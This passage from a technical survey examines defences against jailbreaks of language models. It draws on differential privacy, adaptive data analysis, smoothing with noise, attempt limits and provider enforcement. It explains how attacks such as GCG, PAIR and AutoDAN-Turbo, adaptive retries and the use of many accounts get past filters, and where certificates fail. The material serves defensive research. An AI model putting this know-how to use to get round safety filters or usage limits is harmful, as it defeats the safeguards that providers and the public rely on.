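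Diffix is a commercial system meant to answer unlimited questions with little noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains that each condition in a question, such as "age = 34", has its own "static" noise, which stays the same in every question that uses the condition. A second layer of noise also depends on which people match the whole question. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed that an analyst could get new noise by rewriting a question in a logically equivalent form. It also showed that the second layer revealed information about the people who matched, because the noise depended on who they were. On four real datasets, the paper's attack inferred a private attribute for at least 93% of users, with an accuracy of 93% to 97% and a median of 304 questions per user. A version that used fewer questions needed at most 32 per user and was 92% accurate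 for the 55% of users it targeted.

The first weakness would be worse in a jailbreak filter that computes its noise from the prompt. The filter could ignore spaces and capital letters when computing the noise, but a user can word the same request in far more ways in natural language than in a database query.

### Too many answers, too accurate

Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that answers to many different questions can together expose nearly a whole database, so an attacker does not need to ask the same question in different forms. In their model, each of n people has a secret bit, 0 or 1, such as whether they carry the sickle cell trait. Each question asks how many members of a chosen group have a 1, and every answer is within E of the truth.

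An attacker who asks about every possible group can recover all but at most 4E of the bits. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. The attacker picks any list of bits that matches every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list does this. Suppose a list is wrong about more than 4E people. Then it must be wrong in the same direction about more than 2E of them, for instance by giving them 0 when the truth is 1. For the question about exactly that group, the list's count differs from the true count by more than 2E. The answer is within E of the true count, so it is more than E away from the list's count, and the attacker would have rejected the list.

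With 1,000 people and answers within 50 of the truth, the attacker recovers at least 800 of the bits, but this takes 2^1,000 questions, which is impossible in practice. The second part of the theorem gives a practical attack for more accurate answers. The attacker asks about n randomly chosen questions and recovers all but a constant times E² of the bits using linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many inequalities. This bound is useful only when the error is well below √n. For 10,000 people, answers within 10 of the truth leave at most a constant times 100 bits wrong, while for answers within 100 the bound guarantees nothing.

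*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that the theorem assumes strictly bounded noise and does not mean that every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The bounded-noise assumption matters less than it seems, because work that followed the theorem found that the practical attack succeeds even if a quarter of the answers are far off. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports that such an attack worked in practice against Diffix. A defender who wants to answer many questions must therefore let the error grow with the number of questions, even if repeated questions reuse the same noise.

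### A secret sample under adaptive questions

The fixed noise patterns in a jailbreak filter are a secret, and they resemble a random sample that an analyst keeps reusing. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) considers a scientist who has n records drawn at random from a population and wants to estimate m population averages, each to within an error τ. If the scientist chooses all the averages in advance, n needs to grow only with (log m)/τ², because a random sample is unlikely to give a badly wrong estimate of any of them.

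This changes if the scientist chooses each question based on earlier answers. Dinur and Nissim showed that the scientist could reconstruct nearly all the sample after a number of exact answers proportional to n. The scientist could then ask what share of the population matches one of those records. The sample average would be close to 100%, while the true share might be close to zero. Something similar happens by accident in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly adjust their models to improve their score on the same hidden test set and then do worse on new data.

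Adding independent noise to each answer lets the same sample support about n² adaptive questions. If every answer is differentially private with respect to the sample, so is the next question, because the scientist computes it from those answers (the post-processing property). The next question can therefore depend only slightly on any one record. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues prove that a question chosen this way has, with high probability, nearly the same average in the sample as in the population. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later gave the best possible form of this result.

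Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that n² is also roughly the limit for any computationally efficient method, under a standard assumption from cryptography. Slower methods can answer a number of questions nearly exponential in n. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, show that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any method without random choices fail after about n questions.

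These papers do not discuss jailbreaks, but smoothing with fixed noise fits their setting closely:

| Adaptive data analysis | Smoothing with fixed noise |
|---|---|
| Population | All possible noise patterns |
| Sample of n records | The n patterns that the defence reuses |
| Question | A prompt or image |
| Average in the sample | Share of the reused patterns that lead to a refusal |
| Average in the population | Share of all patterns that lead to a refusal |

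An attacker may find a prompt that beats the reused noise patterns even though most other patterns would stop it. This is like a scientist finding a trend that exists only in the sample. An ordinary majority vote over fixed patterns makes no random choices once the patterns are chosen, so it can fail after about n adaptive prompts. Adding a little fresh noise to the vote share before acting on it would let the defence withstand about n² such prompts.

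Differential privacy's guarantees carry over to jailbreak defences more securely than its impossibility results do. The impossibility results assume that an analyst can ask any question about a record, whereas a jailbreaker can ask only for what the model happens to compute from a prompt. They also assume numerical answers, while a filter may reveal only whether it refused. A fixed-noise filter might therefore withstand many more than n prompts, which is consistent with the experiments on smoothing.

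But the guarantees need large samples. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of records, n, needed to answer k adaptive questions with error α. If the records can take enough different values, n must be at least about √k/α + 1/α². For 1,000 questions and an error of 0.1, that is about 400 records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

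### A private vote among copies

Streaming algorithms face the same problem in a form closer to a deployed defence. In an example from Woodruff and Zhou's survey, an algorithm estimates the sum of the squared counts of the different items in a stream. At the start, it gives each kind of item a random sign, +1 or −1. It keeps only a running total, adds each arriving item's sign to it, and squares that total to get its estimate. For a stream chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average because the random signs make the cross terms cancel.

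An attacker who sees the estimates can learn the signs. If the stream begins with many copies of one item, adding a single copy of another raises the estimate when their signs agree and lowers it when they differ. If deletions are allowed, the attacker can then delete everything except, for example, one copy each of 500 items with the same sign. The correct answer is 500, but the algorithm estimates 500², or 250,000.

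One remedy is to run q copies of the algorithm with separate random choices and use each for a single answer. Nothing an attacker learns from one answer then helps against the next, but q questions take q copies. Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, reduced this to about √q by treating the random choices as the private data. Ben-Eliezer, Eden and Onak (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming via Dense–Sparse Trade-offs*, give a simplified version:

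1. Draw k separate random strings, and start one copy of the algorithm with each.
2. Feed every new item to all k copies.
3. When someone asks for an answer, collect the k estimates and round them to a coarse scale.
4. Publish a differentially private median, which is a randomly chosen value near the middle of the estimates.

The k random strings form the database, one string per record. Each private median depends only slightly on any one string, and by the composition rules the total ε for all q answers is at most 0.01. The attacker chooses each new item based on the published answers, so by post-processing that choice is also private.

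The result from adaptive data analysis implies that, with high probability, the share of the k copies that are right about the attacker's stream is within 0.1 of the share of all possible random strings that would be right about it. The original algorithm is right with probability at least 0.9 on any fixed stream, so at least 80% of the copies are right. The private median has at least 40% of the estimates on each side, and at most 20% are wrong, so it must lie between correct estimates.

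The √q comes from advanced composition, which limits each answer to an ε of about 0.01/√q. A smaller ε makes the private median more random, and its rank can be off by about 1/ε. k has to be larger than this error for the median to stay near the middle, so k grows with √q.

The full method of Hassidim and colleagues also needs fewer copies when the correct answer rarely changes. It privately checks whether the last published answer still agrees with enough of the copies and computes a new median only if it does not. The number of copies then grows with the square root of the number of changes, not with the number of questions. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that this square root is unavoidable for some problems, but they do better on others by using features specific to those problems.

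### Hidden noise in a jailbreak filter

The theorem behind this method is about summaries of data, so applying it to jailbreaks is an inference. A filter would keep k secret noise patterns, classify each prompt under all of them and act on a differentially private majority vote. If the theorem's conditions held, the filter would classify every prompt correctly under at least 80% of the patterns, even after the attacker had seen q decisions.

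The main condition is that at least 90% of all possible noise patterns give the right decision on each prompt fixed in advance. Certificates can establish this for prompts close to a request that the model refuses. The ten-copy vote in the running image example meets the condition for small enough alterations, so votes like it could serve as the copies. Nobody has shown that the condition holds for adversarial prompts in general, and the fluent jailbreaks that got past SmoothLLM in the audit by Pratap and colleagues suggest that it does not.

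The theorem protects only against an attacker who exploits the particular noise in use. A jailbreak that works under most noise patterns succeeds even if the attacker doesn't know the secret, and a private majority vote would still return the wrong decision.

The number of copies needed is also far higher than √q suggests. To withstand 1,000 adaptive prompts with a total failure probability of 5%, the formula of Ben-Eliezer and colleagues requires nearly 400,000 copies, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. Using a new copy for each prompt would take only 1,000, and this approach would need fewer copies than the formula up to billions of prompts. A tighter proof could reduce these numbers, but a filter can more simply use the 31-copy vote with fresh noise, which already meets the same target if 90% of noisy copies of every harmful prompt lead to a refusal.

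Streaming algorithms cannot easily use fresh noise, because they have already combined the old data with the old random choices and discarded the data. A filter receives each prompt whole and can draw new noise with very little computation. Private voting would make more sense where the secret is hard to replace, such as a set of detectors that a developer has trained separately from different random starting points. The developer can't retrain them for every prompt, so limiting what their combined decisions reveal could be worthwhile. The same condition would apply, though, and detectors trained on similar data may well fail on the same prompts.

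## Limits on the number of attempts

Even with a 31-copy vote and fresh noise, the total risk of a breach grows with every attempt. A defender who wants to cap that risk must eventually stop the attempts or make later ones less likely to succeed. Privacy researchers have worked out rules for when to stop answering questions about a database.

### Odometers and filters

The usual composition rules assume that an analyst fixes the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance, which real analysts rarely do. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an analyst who keeps asking questions until a noisy answer exceeds some value. Nobody can promise a total ε beforehand, because the analyst may ask arbitrarily many questions.

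A privacy odometer deals with this by keeping a running bound on the privacy loss. In the simplest version, the hospital starts at zero and adds the ε of each answer. If three answers have ε values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the readings are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

A privacy filter enforces a limit instead. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, prove that the following version works when each step has δ = 0:

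1. Choose a total ε and δ before the first question.
2. When the analyst proposes a question with privacy cost ε_i, add ε_i² to a running sum S.
3. If √(2 ln(1/δ) · S) + S/2 now exceeds the total ε, halt without answering.
4. Otherwise, answer and let the analyst choose the next question and its ε.

The test in step 3 is the advanced composition formula, so the analyst loses nothing by choosing each ε along the way. The original filter of Rogers and colleagues also allowed this, but with much larger constants. With δ = 10⁻⁶, a limit of 5.76 lets S reach 1. An analyst who has asked 50 questions at ε = 0.1 has brought S to 0.5, and can still ask 50 more at ε = 0.1, 200 at ε = 0.05, or two at ε = 0.5. The image defence of Shpilevskiy and colleagues uses a similar filter within a single answer.

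Rogers and colleagues show that an odometer can give readings that are too low if it simply puts the ε values so far into the same formula and reports the total. The formula allows a small chance δ that the true loss exceeds the bound at a stopping point fixed in advance. An analyst who watches the answers can instead stop when the loss happens to be high, and a long series of questions gives many chances to do so. A valid odometer's bound has to hold at every possible stopping point at once, so its readings are sometimes higher. For a database of n records, the extra factor is at most about √(log log n), or roughly 1.6 for a million records. Another approach is to run several filters with different limits side by side, but *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out that a finite number of filters gives only approximate readings.

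### Paying only for answers above a threshold

Filters and odometers charge for every answer. The sparse vector technique charges almost nothing for most of them, provided that the analyst only wants to know which answers exceed a threshold. Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer (2020), in *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, describe the basic procedure for questions with a sensitivity of 1:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold once, and keep the result secret.
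2. For each question, add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the true answer.
3. If the noisy answer is below the noisy threshold, report "below" and take the next question.
4. Otherwise, report "above" and halt.

The whole run has a privacy loss of ε, however many times the hospital reports "below". With ε = 0.5, the noise on each answer has a scale of 8. If the hospital instead published 1,000 counts with that much noise, each would have a privacy loss of 0.125, for a total of 125 under basic composition.

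Keeping the noisy threshold secret stops the privacy loss from growing with the number of "below" reports. Suppose that every report so far is "below", and that adding one patient's record raises every count by 1. If the noisy threshold were also 1 higher, every comparison would come out the same way. Under Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, a threshold 1 higher is less likely by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). This single shift covers all the comparisons, so together they use only half of ε, however many there are. The final "above" report uses the other half.

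To allow c "above" reports before halting, the hospital can raise the noise scale for each answer to 4c/ε. This limit is easy to get wrong. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) examined six versions of the technique and found that four did not provide the claimed privacy. Two of those four had no limit on "above" reports and did not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

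Kaplan and colleagues also propose a version that deletes a person's record after it has contributed to k "above" answers and continues with the remaining records. The privacy loss grows roughly as √k, where k counts one person's contributions rather than all the "above" answers. This is closer to how an online service works, since one person can reach a limit while others continue.

### A budget for breaches

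A model service could run a filter on breach probability instead of ε. Let p_i be the highest breach probability that request i could have, given everything the attacker has seen. The service adds up these values and stops answering before the sum exceeds a tolerated total B. As with the union bound, the chance of at least one breach is then at most B, even against an adaptive attacker.

For example, if each attempt has a 10⁻⁵ probability of causing a breach and the tolerated total probability is 1%, the limit is 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000 attempts. The exact retry formula gives 1,005.

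The service can also lower the risk of each further attempt instead of stopping. After 900 attempts, the accumulated breach risk is 0.9%, which leaves 0.1% before the limit. That allows 100 more attempts at the same breach probability, or 1,000 if an additional safety check cuts the probability to 10⁻⁶ per attempt.

A limit that resets gives much weaker protection. If an account gets 1,000 attempts every day, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 97%. To keep that chance at 1%, the account could get fewer than three attempts a day.

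All of these numbers depend on p, which is harder to know than ε. The hospital chooses the noise, so it can calculate the privacy loss from each answer. A service has to estimate its breach probability from many test runs. An attacker who finds a prompt with a breach probability of 10⁻³ uses up the whole 1% in ten attempts.

### Which requests to count

The safest rule is to count every request, since any of them could be an attack. But an honest user who sends 50 requests a day would reach a lifetime limit of 1,000 in 20 days.

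Counting only the requests that a classifier flags as risky spares most of these users. Suppose the service closes an account after ten flags, and the classifier flags at least a fraction d of jailbreak attempts. An attacker then gets at most 10/d attempts on average. If p is 10⁻⁵, the total risk is at most 1% as long as d is at least 1%, so even a poor classifier would be enough.

The false alarm rate determines how many honest users this rule stops. If the classifier wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, a user who sends 5,000 requests gets five flags on average, and about 3% of such users reach ten. With one false alarm in 10,000 requests, almost none do. But the rate differs greatly between users. A security researcher whose work triggers a flag once in 100 requests would lose the account after about 1,000 requests.

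Counting only flagged requests toward a user's limit resembles the sparse vector technique, which uses up privacy budget only when it reports that a result is above a threshold. "Below" reports provably use no additional budget, because the secret threshold hides each patient's influence. There is no similar proof that unflagged requests are safe to leave uncounted. An unflagged request may get a harmful answer, and the limit never applies to an attacker whose prompts don't trigger the classifier.

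A service could also count near-duplicates, meaning repeated or lightly edited versions of one request. When the count reaches a limit, the service could repeat its earlier refusal instead of closing the account, so the attacker would get no new random draw.

| What the service counts | Attempts it misses | Honest users it affects |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | None from the same account | Almost every regular user |
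| Flagged requests | Those the classifier does not recognise | People who work on sensitive subjects |
| Near-duplicates | Thoroughly reworded requests | People who revise a prompt many times, and programs that apply one template to many documents |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

The largest providers mainly count flagged requests and respond in stages. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer's organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Developers can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation, but OpenAI can't currently reverse such an individual block. OpenAI may apply these restrictions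 to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how customers can temporarily lose access to its models with advanced hacking abilities once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the developer has supplied identifiers, OpenAI can restrict the individual user after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may restrict the entire organisation. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and customers can appeal before the seven-day restriction ends.

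OpenAI can also leave an account open but make its later requests harder to exploit. If the account has recently sent many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may run additional checks on every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests on other subjects. The checks end after a period without such activity, and new risky requests extend them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company trained this model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The system card also reports resistance to jailbreaks by number of attempts, where the model passes a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n.

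Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, among other reasons. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to business customers who connect their own software to its models depend on thresholds of violations across the customer's whole account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

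These figures do not show how many honest users a limit on jailbreak attempts would stop. They include bans for using the service from unsupported countries and for breaking other terms, and many banned users never appeal. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledged that the safeguards could inconvenience harmless users, but did not measure this effect.

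None of these enforcement documents gives a numerical threshold for flagged requests or a tolerated total risk. The companies respond to signs of misuse, whereas a privacy filter halts at a total calculated in advance. The companies' temporary restrictions limit how fast an attacker can make attempts but do not cap the number of attempts over a year.

### Who shares the budget

Everyone who queries a dataset shares its privacy budget. If two analysts ask the hospital about the same patients, their questions draw on the same total. The hospital only has to count its own answers and doesn't need to know who is asking, so an analyst can't get around the limit by opening a second account.

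A model service could in principle do the same by limiting the total breach probability across all its users. But if each request had a breach probability of 10⁻⁵, a 1% limit would allow only 1,000 requests from everyone combined. The service would then have to close, and a single attacker could force it to by using up the requests. Closing would leave a chatbot with no use, whereas a hospital that stops answering questions only withholds some statistics.

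The service therefore has to limit attempts per account, and these limits work only if it can tell which accounts belong to the same person. If each account is held to a 1% risk of a breach, an attacker with 69 accounts has an even chance of at least one breach, and an attacker with 1,000 is almost certain to succeed. OpenAI tells developers that its blocks are effective only if the developers prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

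If a provider links accounts too readily, people who share an office network or a company subscription may look like one user, and one person's violations can then shut out the others, as when OpenAI restricts a whole organisation. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that defences based on request history need additional measures against persistent attackers, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones.

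If opening an account costs money, a limit on attempts per account sets an average price for a breach. With 1,000 attempts per account and a breach probability of 10⁻⁵ per attempt, an attacker needs about 100 accounts on average for one breach, which comes to about $1,000 at $10 per account. If the service instead closes an account after ten flags and its classifier catches 90% of attempts, each account lasts for about 11 attempts, and the average price rises to about $90,000. Identity checks can raise the cost of an account further, but they take away honest users' anonymity and exclude people who lack the required documents.

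## What noise costs, and how much can be recovered

Noise alters every request, including those from people who never try a jailbreak, whereas a limit on attempts stops only the users who reach it. Noise makes ordinary answers worse, and each extra noisy copy of a request takes another run of the model. In some models, it also weakens refusals. Newer defences recover much of the lost quality by repairing the noisy text or training the model to read it, though several of them undermine the guarantee.

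### Which losses are unavoidable

In privacy, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose the hospital wants to publish k counts with a total μ of 1. The squares of the μ values add up, so each count can have a μ of only 1/√k, which requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √k. A single count is then off by about 1, each of 100 counts by about 10, and each of 10,000 counts by about 100. A better mechanism can reduce the error when the questions overlap, but Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack limits how much.

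The same arithmetic applies to a defence that takes several noisy views of one image, but that defence can offset the extra noise by averaging the views. A model that uses a protected passage again for every token cannot offset the noise this way, and under DP-Fusion's strictest bounds, answers were hardly more accurate than with the passage deleted.

If a defence draws fresh noise for each request, it does not need to add more noise as the number of requests grows, because each prompt is a new input rather than another question about an earlier one.

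Certified jailbreak defences also have an unavoidable loss, because they must refuse some harmless prompts. For example, "How do I kill a process?" is a harmless question about computers, but it differs by only one word from "How do I kill a person?" A defence that guarantees a refusal for every prompt within one word of the second question must also refuse the first. A larger certified radius includes more such harmless prompts, whatever noise the defender chooses.

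### Worse answers to ordinary requests

IFEval and AlpacaEval are commonly used to measure the damage to ordinary answers. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase letters. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and its score is the share on which another model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference answer. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) proposed RESTA, a defence that adds noise to embeddings instead of characters, and reported both scores for Vicuna. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later reported both scores for RESTA and SmoothLLM.

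| Model | Test | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | AlpacaEval | 61.5% | 27.8% | 50.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | IFEval | 47.0% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlpacaEval | 53.2% | 14.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | IFEval | 38.3% | 18.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 68.7% | 17.2% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 61.6% | 31.3% | 57.0% |

SmoothLLM halved the IFEval score on all three models and lowered the AlpacaEval score even more. It gives the user an answer to one of the altered copies of the prompt, in which a tenth of the characters may be wrong. More capable models may lose less. In Lin and colleagues' tests of disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, SmoothLLM reduced GPT-3.5's IFEval score from 63.2% to 44.0%, a loss of 30%.

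A system can avoid much of this loss by using the noisy copies only to decide whether to refuse, then answering the original prompt if it passes the vote. A certificate for refusal still holds, because the system never answers a prompt that fails the vote. The jailbreak detector that Lin and colleagues propose in the study with the table above also answers the original prompt, and it scored 61.2% and 47.0% on Vicuna, almost the same as no defence. The remaining loss for users comes from wrongful refusals. However, a jailbreak that gets past the vote reaches the model intact.

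### When noise weakens refusals

Noise can also make a model less safe. The audit by Pratap and colleagues suggested this for misspelt text, and the evidence for images is broader. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added plain Gaussian noise to an image and paired it with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic language. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.1, a fifth of the σ = 0.5 used in the earlier certificates. The team counted an answer as a failure if it scored above 0.5 on any of several toxicity measures.

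| Model | Toxic answers, clean image | Toxic answers, noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| InternVL2 8B | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 45.4% | 46.4% |
| Ivy-VLM 3B | 29.9% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 43.9% | 51.5% |

The smallest of these rises could be due to chance, but the rate rose in all seven models. For the last four, it rose further with stronger noise, reaching 42.0% for Ivy-VLM at a standard deviation of 0.27. Nobody had optimised the noise to cause harm. The test measures toxic language rather than compliance with dangerous requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

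Noise still helps against a deliberately altered image. On MiniGPT-4, the strongest image attack raised the toxic rate to 67.2%, and DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes most of it, lowered it to 44.5%. That is almost exactly the rate for a clean image with plain noise. The defence removed the effect of the attack, but the toxic rate was still about ten points higher than for a clean image without noise.

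Wang and colleagues recovered this loss by training the models on noisy images. They used 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones and added noise to 70% of the images. MiniGPT-4's toxic rate fell to 16.0% on clean images and 16.5% on noisy ones, with no loss on a test of general helpfulness. InternVL2 improved less, to 29.9% and 34.5%, and its helpfulness score on clean images fell from 59.9% to 56.2%. The safety examples probably account for much of the improvement, since the rates on clean images fell too. Under a moderate image attack, the trained MiniGPT-4 gave toxic answers to 13.6% of prompts with DiffPure and 53.7% without it. The paper does not describe an attack aimed at the purifier and the model together, and the method has no certificate.

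Noise in text embeddings can instead restore a refusal. In their detection study, Lin and colleagues took successful jailbreaks and changed the embedding of the last token by varying amounts. For every jailbreak they examined, some amount made the model refuse. An exhaustive search found no amount that made it refuse the harmless prompts. But as the noise grew, the model switched back and forth between refusing and complying, and very strong noise produced gibberish. Noise in deeper layers rarely restored a refusal.

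Their detector therefore searches for noise that triggers a refusal and rejects the prompt if it finds any. It caught 52% to 68% of jailbreaks from AutoDAN-Turbo, a strong automated attack that combines many strategies, and wrongly rejected at most 2% of harmless prompts. Rejecting a prompt after a single refusal resembles the very low thresholds that Chen and colleagues needed for their certificates. But the search chooses noise based on earlier responses instead of drawing it from a fixed distribution, so those proofs do not apply.

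### The price of each copy

A vote over ten copies takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. With their disrupt-and-rectify defence, Lin and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for one copy, 1.6 seconds for two and 7.7 seconds for ten. Two copies did nearly as well as ten against ready-made GCG suffixes, which succeeded at most 1% of the time in both cases. Two may not be enough against attackers who retry, because extra copies further reduce the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

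Proving something about the vote takes far more copies. Suppose all ten copies lead to refusals. If the true refusal rate is q, this happens with probability q¹⁰. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows 2.5% error on each side, so its lower end is the q for which q¹⁰ = 0.025, which is 0.69. The table shows how slowly the certified radius grows even when every copy leads to a refusal:

| Copies, all refusals | Lower bound on refusal rate | Certified radius (σ = 0.5) |
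|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.964 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.9963 | 1.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.99963 | 1.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.999963 | 1.98 |

A developer can do this work in advance on a set of harmful requests, so users do not have to wait for it. But the last row takes 10,000 times as many runs as the first for a radius eight times as large, and that radius is still much smaller than the faint change to every pixel.

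Testing for rare breaches is also slow. To show with 95% confidence that the breach probability is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a breach, the smallest n for which (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ is at most 0.05. At 7.7 seconds per vote, these trials would take one machine about nine months.

For a single fixed prompt, the defender can bound the vote's failure rate with far fewer tests by testing individual copies. If ties count as refusals, a ten-copy vote fails only when at least six copies lead to compliance. The chance of this is below one in a million if each copy leads to compliance at most 4.2% of the time, and seventy refusals in a row from individual copies are enough to show that with 95% confidence. This works because the defender knows that the copies have independent noise. It does not help with untested prompts, which an attacker will look for.

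### Why repairing the noisy text is allowed

A defence can repair each noisy copy before the model acts on it. If the repair program uses only the noisy copy, the repair is post-processing, so the certificate still holds.

Repair helps by raising the share of copies that lead to a refusal. For example, if a defence masks 80% of the tokens and follows the majority, a refusal rate of 80% is enough to prove protection against one changed token under the masking condition given earlier. If repair raises the rate to 99%, the same proof covers three changed tokens.

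If the repair program also sees the original prompt, however, an attacker's change can reach the model without passing through the noise.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, avoid this problem by masking random words and asking the language model itself to fill the gaps. When they mask more than about 60% of the words, they delete the masks instead, because the model's guesses then tend to change the meaning. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, masking alone reduced accuracy from 89% to 84%, and filling the gaps raised it to 90%. Their proof covers replaced words in classification tasks like this one, and they report no certificates for jailbreaks.

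The jailbreak tests on Vicuna 13B included PAIR's fluent rewrites. When PAIR targeted the defended system directly, the model refused 68% of harmful requests with 30% of the words masked and then repaired, compared with 28% without a defence. Masking without repair reached 66%, so repair added little at this noise level. Repair helped more with 5% of the words masked, raising refusals from 40% to 64%.

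### Noise in the embeddings and a vote on each token

RESTA keeps the words and adds noise to their embeddings. It makes ten noisy copies of the user's text, and the model predicts a next token for each. The most common prediction becomes the next token of the answer, and RESTA adds it to all ten copies. After 20 tokens, the model continues from the original prompt alone. Hase and colleagues reason that an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so the defence needs the extra computation only at the start.

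The tests used ready-made jailbreaks, with one prompt per request. With the stronger of two noise settings, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 94% to 2%, and PAIR's fell from 84% to 30%. The lighter setting preserved almost all of the AlpacaEval score (60.5%), but PAIR then succeeded half the time.

RESTA has no certificate, and its design would make one hard to add. From the 21st token, the model works from the original prompt, so post-processing no longer covers the answer. The noise in these GCG and PAIR results is a second obstacle because it only stretches or shrinks each embedding along its own direction, to preserve meaning. Two words whose embeddings point in different directions therefore almost never produce the same noisy embedding, and someone who sees the noisy version can tell which word it came from. In privacy terms, δ is 1, which is no protection. Ordinary Gaussian noise,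 which Hase and colleagues also tried, does not have this problem.

### Filtering out the bad copies

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) try to enlarge the certificate in *CluCERT* by discarding noisy copies whose meaning has changed. A language model first shortens the prompt to its most important words. The defence then masks some of these words, replaces them with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and takes a vote within the largest group. Taking synonyms from a dictionary is much faster than asking a language model to fill the gaps, and the whole process ran about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoised smoothing.

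The reported gains are modest. With GPT-3.5, the average certificate covered 3.51 changed words in news articles and 1.58 in film reviews, compared with 3.08 and 1.38 for self-denoised smoothing. The filter itself raised the average by about 0.1 words in each case.

These certificates hold only under an assumption about the model's predictions. Let Δ be the chance that at least one changed word is left unmasked. CluCERT's theorem limits the drop in the winning label's share to γΔ, where γ is the highest chance that an unmasked change alters the prediction. Setting γ = 1 would always be safe, but Wang and colleagues estimate γ from the winning label's share on the unattacked text, assuming that the prediction is roughly independent of which words are left unmasked. An attacker will choose the words that matter most, so this assumption is least reliable under attack, when the certificate is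 needed.

A more basic problem is that the repair step can break a requirement of the proof, which is that two prompts differing only in masked words produce the same repaired text. Looking up a synonym requires the original word, so different masked words can lead to different replacements. The implementation also filters copies by their similarity to the original text. Both steps let the attacker's change bypass the mask. The abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the experiments cover only classification and arithmetic problems, with attacks that misspell or replace words.

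### Training the model to read incomplete prompts

A developer can also train the model to work with an incomplete prompt instead of repairing it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on safety prompts with a random share of the tokens hidden, so that it learns to recognise a harmful request from fragments. At run time, the defence hides a random 30% of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt, but none of the system's own instructions, and takes a vote.

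The paper reports that this kept accuracy on ordinary questions at 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM, while GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The comparison probably favours the new method, because only its model had the extra training and the paper set SmoothLLM's noise to match the new method's rate of hidden tokens. If that means changing 30% of the characters, it is three times SmoothLLM's usual level. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. The paper describes this accuracy test as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but a second table gives an MMLU score of 67.9% for the same setting.

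That second table does show the trade-off clearly:

| Share of tokens visible | MMLU accuracy | Claimed median radius, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 |
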